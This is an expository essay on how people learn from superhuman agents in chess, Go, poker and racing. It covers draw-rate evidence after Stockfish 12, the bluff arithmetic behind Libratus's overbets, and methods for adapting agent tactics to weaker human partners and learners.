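Stockfish, the strongest free chess program, began using a neural network to evaluate positions in version 12, released in September 2020. This version was rated about 130 points higher than version 11 and ran on an ordinary laptop. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, looked for signs that human players had improved as a result.

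Ratings alone could not show whether chess players as a group had improved, because a rating depends on results against other rated players. If everybody improves by the same amount, nobody's rating has to change. Draws can reveal such an improvement because stronger players draw more of their games.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove used 3.9 million tournament chess games with long time limits, played between March 2015 and November 2023. They compared games from before the pandemic with those from September 2021 onwards. The share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 percent, although ratings barely changed. It also rose by about four percentage points when the same two players met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing does not explain the increase.

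The researchers then worked out which rating before the pandemic had produced similar results:

equivalent earlier rating = 560 + 0.792 × later rating

On this scale, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like a 2144 player before it, and a 1700 player performed like a 1906 player. Weaker players therefore seem to have gained more.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove say they did not observe the players' moves, openings, preparation or use of engines. Stockfish 12 appeared in the middle of the pandemic, when there were far fewer tournaments. People who had practised online for a year and a half could have returned stronger but with their old ratings, whether or not they had used the new program. In March 2024 the International Chess Federation raised ratings below 2000 because it was concerned that they had drifted too low. The study is good evidence that results at a given rating changed,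 but much weaker evidence that Stockfish 12 caused the change.

The extra draws also cannot show which ideas players adopted. If players had mainly copied AlphaZero's sacrifices, one might expect more decisive games, although a sound sacrifice often ends in a draw too. Better preparation and defence would fit the extra draws at least as well.

### Do players now have less style?

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, asked 50 people whether heavy reliance on AI had reduced the differences in style between chess players, and 60 percent agreed. Most respondents were connected with a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025. They included team players, arbiters and independent experts.

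With 50 answers, the figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points even if the researchers had chosen respondents at random. The question also followed a paragraph on why people worry that players are becoming more alike, which may have encouraged agreement. In the same survey, 92 percent said playing styles exist, and all agreed that surprise and variability still matter in games between humans. When asked to name the main style of each of ten leading grandmasters, respondents largely agreed on only four.

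The survey records an impression of sameness, which could have causes other than AI. In Go, the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Over the same period, many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that attributing such convergence to AI requires separating its effect from that of the networks through which players share information. Chess players also had databases and online play long before AlphaZero.

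### Libratus's enormous bets

In poker, a player can copy a machine's action exactly and still miss what makes it safe. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown, one of Libratus's creators, says people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. With 100 dollars in the pot, an adventurous player might bet 150, but Libratus sometimes bet about 10,000.

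A bet larger than the pot is called an overbet. Good players had mostly avoided very large overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. When Libratus overbet, a professional with even the second-best possible hand could sit for five minutes wondering whether the program had the best hand or was bluffing.

A simplified example shows why the bet works. Suppose the bettor has either the best hand or nothing, and the opponent has a hand that beats only a bluff. The pot is P and the bet is B. An opponent who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. Calling and folding are equally good when the share of bluffs among the bets is

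B / (P + 2B)

At that share, the bettor wins the pot on average whatever the opponent does. Larger bets allow more bluffs:

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bluffs | Bluffs for every 100 strong hands |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 33 |
| 100 | 33% | 50 |
| 150 | 38% | 60 |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 99 |

With 100 strong hands, a player who bets the size of the pot can also bluff with 50 worthless hands. A player who bets 10,000 into a pot of 100 can bluff with 99. An overbet, which is a bet larger than the pot, therefore lets a player win with more worthless hands, but only if bluffs and strong hands are in the right proportion. If a player overbets only with strong hands, attentive opponents will fold every time, and the player would have earned more from smaller bets that were sometimes called.

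Bluffing too often is much worse. If the share of bets that are bluffs is five percentage points too high and the opponent always calls, the mistake loses an average of 15 dollars per bet when the bet is 100 dollars, but 1,005 dollars when it is 10,000. Anyone can make an overbet, but it leaves little margin for error. The example also assumes that the opponent cannot hold the best hand. If the opponent might, betting 10,000 dollars to win 100 is far more dangerous.

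A spectator would find it very hard to learn the right proportion by watching. In this example, an opponent has to call only about 1 percent of the 10,000-dollar bets to stop bluffs from making a profit. If opponents called that rarely, a spectator would see the bettor's cards about once in 100 overbets and would need to watch thousands of overbets to tell a balanced player from a reckless one.

At the end of each day, the professionals who played Libratus received a list of every hand it had held, whereas a poker player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. They still lost, but they could study which hands it had used for its overbets.

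According to Brown, overbetting was one of the main techniques these players said they would use more. He says it has since become much more popular in high-stakes games and that professionals now train with bots. He stresses that a player has to overbet "in the right spots, with the right balance of hands". Brown helped build the program, and he gives no figures for how often professionals now overbet or how large their bets are.

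### Could players use only what they could memorise?

Many of the adopted ideas are easy to remember. A player can learn to push the rook's pawn, consider a shoulder hit on the fifth line or play a prepared sacrifice without understanding how a program found the idea. The table of bluffs fits on a small card. Perhaps experts took what they could memorise and left the rest.

Watching the machines' games does not seem to have been enough to improve professional Go. Lee's match with AlphaGo in March 2016 was public, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study which found that the quality of professional moves stayed fairly stable until a free program of the same kind appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably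 more than older ones.

Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. In an earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Shin and colleagues concluded that seeing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions. Players who run a program on their own computers can see which moves it predicts and how it would answer a different reply, which they cannot see in a record of its games.

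Access to a program also makes memorising easier, so this evidence does not rule memorisation out. Memorisation probably explains much of the change in Go openings and elite chess preparation. It does not easily explain why Go moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. It explains poker even less well, because bad players had been making huge bets for years before Libratus, and professionals began to value those bets after seeing the hands behind them.

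It is harder to know which of the machines' ideas experts rejected, because game records show only the moves people played. The clearest refusals come from players who explained their reasons, such as Markus Zijlstra with the German opening in Diplomacy, and the grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's move in one of Schut and colleagues' puzzles. Both noticed the machine's idea and could have played its first move, but they did not trust what would follow.

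## Adjusting an agent's strategy to a weaker player

A player who rejects an agent's tactic, as Markus Zijlstra did with the German opening, may still be able to use a safer version of it. Researchers can change an agent's training, or correct its finished policy, so that its tactics leave more room for human error. The safer version is usually weaker when the agent plays it, and how much weaker depends on the method.

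### Training with the learner's errors

The most direct method gives the agent the learner's mistakes. At each step of training, the simulator takes the action that the agent chose and adds a random error as large as the learner's:

executed action = chosen action + learner's error

The agent still maximises its average return, but it now crashes when the learner would. Lines with a small margin for error no longer give the highest average return, for the same reason that SARSA's random moves led it to learn a path away from the cliff.

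Suppose a corner has grass along the inside. A driver loses 0.01 seconds for every centimetre they stay away from the grass, and 4 seconds if they touch it. If the driver's errors follow a bell curve, the best distance to aim for depends on the standard deviation of those errors.

| Standard deviation of errors | Best distance from the grass | How often the driver touches it | Average time lost |
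|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.2 cm | 1 time in 1,400 | 0.03 s |
| 3 cm | 8.5 cm | 1 time in 400 | 0.09 s |
| 10 cm | 24 cm | 1 time in 110 | 0.27 s |

An agent with 1-centimetre errors learns to pass 3.2 centimetres from the grass. A driver with 10-centimetre errors who copies that line touches the grass on more than a third of attempts and loses 1.5 seconds on average. If the agent trains with 10-centimetre errors, it learns to pass 24 centimetres from the grass, and the same driver loses only 0.27 seconds on that line. Without the added errors, the agent is about 0.2 seconds slower on the 24-centimetre line than on the 3.2-centimetre one.

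The added errors must match the learner's in duration as well as size. If an agent that acts ten times a second gets a new random error at every step, many of the errors cancel out within a corner, whereas a person who brakes late makes one error that affects the whole corner. The agent can also correct a mistake a tenth of a second later, so the simulator should delay the agent's reactions too. Otherwise the agent will learn to leave a margin that is too small for the learner.

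Wang and colleagues built simulated learners of this kind to train the coach in their drone-racing study. A simulated learner chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the return that the expert agent expects from the action, and β increases with the learner's skill. When β is close to zero, the learner acts almost at random. When β is large, it nearly always picks the expert's best action. To simplify the calculation, the researchers replaced this formula with a bell curve of errors around the best action. They concede that simulated learners may not capture all the variety of real ones.

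Changing an expert agent's reward can make the agent easier to copy. One drone-flying agent, rewarded only for success at the task, flew fast but often pointed and turned the drone in ways that a beginner would find hard to understand or imitate. Its designers therefore added a small reward for facing the next gate, along with penalties for speed, tilt and turning. This approach is simpler than simulating a learner's errors, but the designer has to guess which of the agent's habits people can't follow.

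### Penalising bad outcomes

A designer can also leave the agent's actions alone and change what training maximises. One option is a variance penalty:

score = average return − λ × variance

Variance here is the square of the standard deviation, and λ sets how heavily variance counts. Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. At a level of 5 percent, training maximises the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes and ignores the rest.

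In an earlier example, a new racing line earned 60 extra points a lap but led to a crash on one lap in 200 that lost 3,000 points. We assume that the old line earns the same number of points every lap, and count its result as 0.

| Objective | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0 | 44.7 |
| Average return − 0.001 × variance | 0 | −1.9 |
| CVaR at 5 percent | 0 | −246 |

The worst 5 percent of laps on the new line are the 0.5 percent that end in a crash and 4.5 percent that go normally, so their average is (0.5 × −3,000 + 4.5 × 60) / 5 = −246. Training for the average return selects the new line, while either of the other objectives selects the old one, which scores nearly 45 fewer points a lap on average. The new line comes out ahead again if the designer sets λ below about 0.00096 or has CVaR cover more than the worst 25.5 percent of laps.

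A variance penalty also lowers a tactic's score for unusually good results. For example, a third line could match the old one except for a bonus of 3,000 points on one lap in 200. It can never do worse than the old line, but with λ at 0.001 it scores about −30. The bonus doesn't affect CVaR at 5 percent, so the two lines score equally on that measure.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies CVaR to driving in traffic, where other road users are unpredictable. The method trains several critics to predict the whole range of returns from an action, then adjusts the policy to improve the worst part of that range. GT Sophy's critics predicted 32 values, and averaging the lowest two instead of all 32 would have given roughly the CVaR at 6 percent.

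If λ is hard to choose, the designer can set a limit instead. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that maximises the ordinary return while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost below a fixed value. A racing team could use this to find the fastest line that keeps the average time off the track below one second in the worst 5 percent of laps.

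Training an agent with a cautious objective isn't enough to make its tactics suitable for people, because the objective is calculated from the agent's own results. In the hypothetical corner with 10 centimetres to spare on either side, the precise driver misses about once in 1,200 attempts. That driver's CVaR, the average result over the worst 5 percent of attempts, is still a gain of 0.13 seconds, so it favours the fast line. The imprecise driver misses one time in three, so the worst 5 percent are all failures. An agent as precise as the first driver will keep the fast line unless its training also includes human-sized errors.

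### Sharing a side with a weaker engine

A chess player needs positions they can handle after the agent's move. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that play well even though a much weaker partner may take over at any moment. The partner was a version of Maia that imitates Lichess players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the site.

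They used two formats in which each side has a strong engine and a weak one. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before each move decides which engine makes it, and the two cannot consult. In hand and brain, which people also play, the strong engine, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak engine, the hand, then chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The opposing team had the same weak partner and was led by Leela Chess Zero, with a limited search but still an estimated rating of about 3050. Hamade and colleagues compared Leela with three kinds of agent:

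- The tree agent searches ahead in the same way as AlphaZero but relies only on Maia's predictions, so it mostly examines moves that a 1100-rated player might make.
- The expector agent has models of the other players. In the tag-team format, it considers all four possible results of the next two coin flips and picks the move with the best average winning chances. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
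- The attuned agent starts as a copy of Leela and trains further on games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The researchers generated 10,000 such games for each format.

The table gives each agent's score in percent, with a draw counting as half a win. The attuned agent has a separate version for each format.

| Leader of the team | Tag team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
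|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag team), 4.5 (hand and brain) |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

All three agents led their teams to winning scores, although they lost most of their ordinary games against Leela. The results for a second Maia show that being weak and similar to the partner is not enough to achieve this.

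The expector accepts slightly weaker moves of its own. In the tag-team games, each of its moves reduced its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Hamade and colleagues attribute this difference to "helping" and "tricking". An agent helps when its move makes its partner's next move likely to be better, and tricks when its move makes the weak opponent likely to err on the next turn. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more right after the expector's moves than right after its partner's. A version of the expector that only tricked scored 62.5 percent, and one that only helped scored 57 percent.

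Someone who wants moves they can follow up gets more from an agent that helps its partner than from one that tricks its opponents, because tricking works only while the opponent is weak. A high team score does not show whether an agent is helping or tricking. The tree agent had the best score in hand and brain, but its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. The opponents' next move tended to be worse after the tree agent overruled its partner than after Leela did, so tricking seems to explain at least part of the tree agent's success.

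The agents' results also depended on their partner's level. When Hamade and colleagues replaced both teams' weak engines with a Maia that imitates 1900-rated players, the tag-team results of the expector designed for 1100-rated partners fell from 66.5 to 53 percent, and the tree agent's fell from 56.5 to 41.5 percent. Agents designed for 1900-rated partners still beat Leela's team when the partners were rated 1100. The researchers suspect that agents designed for weak players take risks to set traps, and that these risks backfire when a better player avoids the traps. A learner who is unsure of their own level would probably do better with an agent designed for a slightly stronger player.

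The kind of mistakes a weaker partner makes also matters. When the researchers weakened Stockfish to about the strength of the 1100-rated Maia and used it as the partner, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44 percent.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a strong model and a weak one take turns at random writing a solution. The strong model quickly began using less jargon and remained more accurate than the weak model alone. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this to longer chains of reasoning and tests whether the weak model can finish a solution the strong one started.

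### From human-like engines to people

The weak partners in the chess experiments were all programs. To get closer to real players, Hamade and colleagues used 23 engines that each imitated one Lichess player. The expector's only model of its partner was a general Maia of similar rating. The expector's median score was 53.3 percent, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 engines. An agent can therefore help a player even when it knows only the player's rating, but the advantage is much smaller.

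Human-like engines have improved since then. *Chessformer* reports that Maia-3 predicts the exact move in 57.1 percent of positions from fast Lichess games, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia. Maia-3's training data leave out moves made in time trouble, so it may make fewer blunders than a person with ten seconds left. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested another engine, Allie, online against players rated 1000 to 2600. Allie's playing strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points.

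A strong partner can still lead Maia into positions unlike those in human games. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) measured how human-like Maia's choices remained when it played on the same side as Leela. Maia still favored captures and checks, as people do, but it avoided backward moves, which people often overlook, no more than Leela did.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a related method with people. They trained a network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict what a player of a given rating will do and how the game will end if that player carries on. For every legal move, they then calculated

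benefit = expected score after the move − expected score if the player chooses

and gave the player the move with the largest benefit. Both expected scores, unlike Stockfish's evaluation, assume that the player continues alone. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, these moves significantly improved the performance of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill players, they worked about as well as Stockfish's.

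This is good evidence that a move chosen to suit how a person will follow it up can help that person more than the objectively best move. But the players were given the moves during the game, so the study does not show whether they could learn to find such moves themselves. The calculation is exact only if the player gets one move of help per game, because it ignores any later help. In simulations, though, the method still beat the alternatives when it chose up to half of the moves.

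Hamade and colleagues left testing their agents with people to later work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 club players play hand and brain with an ordinary Maia as their partner. The study looked at when people switch between the two roles and found that move quality tended to be lower after a switch. It does not show whether people would play better with a partner like the expector.

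### Altering a finished agent

Retraining an agent takes time, and often only its developers can do it. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) changed GT Sophy's driving without retraining it or knowing its original reward. They considered its racing lines too aggressive because those lines relied on the car staying stable on simulated grass, whereas real grass and tyres change. They aimed to keep the car on the course, which would rule out the skid that Emily Jones saw.

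Residual-MPPI adds a planner on top of the finished policy. The planner needs a model that predicts how the car will respond to steering, throttle and brake. At each step, it does the following:

1. It uses the policy and the car model to work out what GT Sophy would do over the next few moments.
2. It creates many random variations of that plan and predicts where each would take the car.
3. It gives each variation a score.
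4. It averages the variations, with much more weight on those that scored well, and carries out the first action of the result.

The score of a variation is

sum over its steps of γᵗ × [new reward + ω × log π(a|s)]

The new reward penalises leaving the course. The last term, log π(a|s), is higher for actions that GT Sophy is more likely to choose. It stands in for the original reward, which the planner doesn't have. ω sets the term's weight and, as before, γ is the discount factor. Without the last term, a car could avoid the penalty by standing still. When the researchers removed this term, the car left the track completely at the first corner.

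Researchers compared the planner with Residual-SAC, which trains a new policy based on GT Sophy's. The lap times and off-course counts are averages over 30 laps.

| Driver | Lap time | Time steps off course | Laps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.77 s | 93 | none added |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.34 s | 9 | about 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI after fine-tuning | 122.93 s | 4.4 | about 100 more |
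| Residual-SAC | 130.00 s | 0.9 | over 80,000 |

Fine-tuned Residual-MPPI spent 95 percent fewer steps off the course than GT Sophy, and its laps were 4 percent slower. Its remaining violations were slight touches of the boundary. Residual-SAC left the course even less often, but it drove so cautiously that it lost more than 12 seconds a lap. Residual-SAC still could not complete a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

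Sony AI compares 100 laps of data with 80,000. The 100 laps were used only to fine-tune the car model, which had already learned from about 2,000 laps, so the ratio is closer to 1:38. Fine-tuning made the car both faster and less likely to leave the course, so some of the lost lap time also came from errors in the model.

The altered agent follows a rule that GT Sophy could break, but it is no less precise, so it may keep all its tyres on the course and still pass 5 centimetres from the edge. A coach who wanted a line for learners could penalise coming within, say, half a metre of the edge, then test the line with errors as large as learners make. The method requires access to the agent's action probabilities, which someone who only races against GT Sophy in the game does not have.

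### Practising before a failure is costly

The learner can also practise in a simulator, where failures damage nothing, until their success rate is above the break-even rate. Coaching by a program can speed this up, although the type of help matters.

In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 48 people on a simulated Thunderhill West track. Everyone drove eight test laps, 25 practice laps and, after a ten-minute break, eight more test laps. One group practised alone. The second practised with an autopilot that turned the steering wheel for them throughout. In the third group, the autopilot began with full control and gave it up gradually, depending on how well the driver did on each lap. Nobody had steering help in the test laps.

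| | Practised alone | Constant help | Fading help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test laps completed before practice | 82% | 81% | 87% |
| Test laps completed after practice | over 90% | over 90% | 100% |
| Average time of completed laps after practice | 112.19 s | 111.92 s | 108.76 s |
| Area driven outside the track after practice | 64 m² | 111 m² | 19 m² |

The group with fading help was reliably faster than both other groups. It also stayed closer to the track, though its advantage in this over the people who practised alone could be due to chance. The group with constant help did no better than the people who practised alone. It scored about 95 out of 100 at the end of practice, with the autopilot steering, but only 63 without it.

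The autopilot controlled the car's speed throughout, so people learned only to steer. Shen and colleagues also capped the speed at 27.5 metres per second, below what the autopilot could manage alone. At higher speeds, even a small disagreement between driver and autopilot over the steering would have caused serious failures. The autopilot was a planning program and had not invented any tactics. A test after ten minutes also does not show how much people remember a week later.

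Practising one control at a time may help too. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), 30 people who had never driven on a race track practised in a simulator for five minutes, either alone or with a program. The program mostly handled two of the three controls (steering, throttle and brake) and left the driver fully in charge of the one they seemed most ready to improve. Lap times fell by 29 seconds for drivers who practised with the program and by 11 seconds for those who practised alone. The number of times drivers crossed the edge of their lane or left the track fell by 33.5 with the program and by 3.4 without it. The share of laps completed within three minutes rose by 28 percentage points with the program and by 7 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

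*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* reports that watching an agent drive is not enough to learn its line. The 41 beginners in the experiment were about 14 seconds faster after riding with the agent, but those who only watched ended up further from its line than before. Two of the groups that also received instructions did better on this measure. One of these groups gained less top speed than the people who only watched, perhaps because its members were concentrating on where to put the car.

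A driver working towards an agent's tactic can start with a wide margin and reduce it as their errors shrink. After a failure, they can restart just before the corner, so they reach it at a realistic speed. Wang and colleagues did the same in the drone study by restarting learners one gate before the one they had missed. They also had learners fly one lap without help after every three coached laps to measure their progress. In the corner beside the grass, a driver whose typical error falls from 10 to 5 centimetres can aim 13 centimetres from the edge instead of 24. That gains about 0.12 seconds on average without the driver ever having to attempt the agent's 3-centimetre line.
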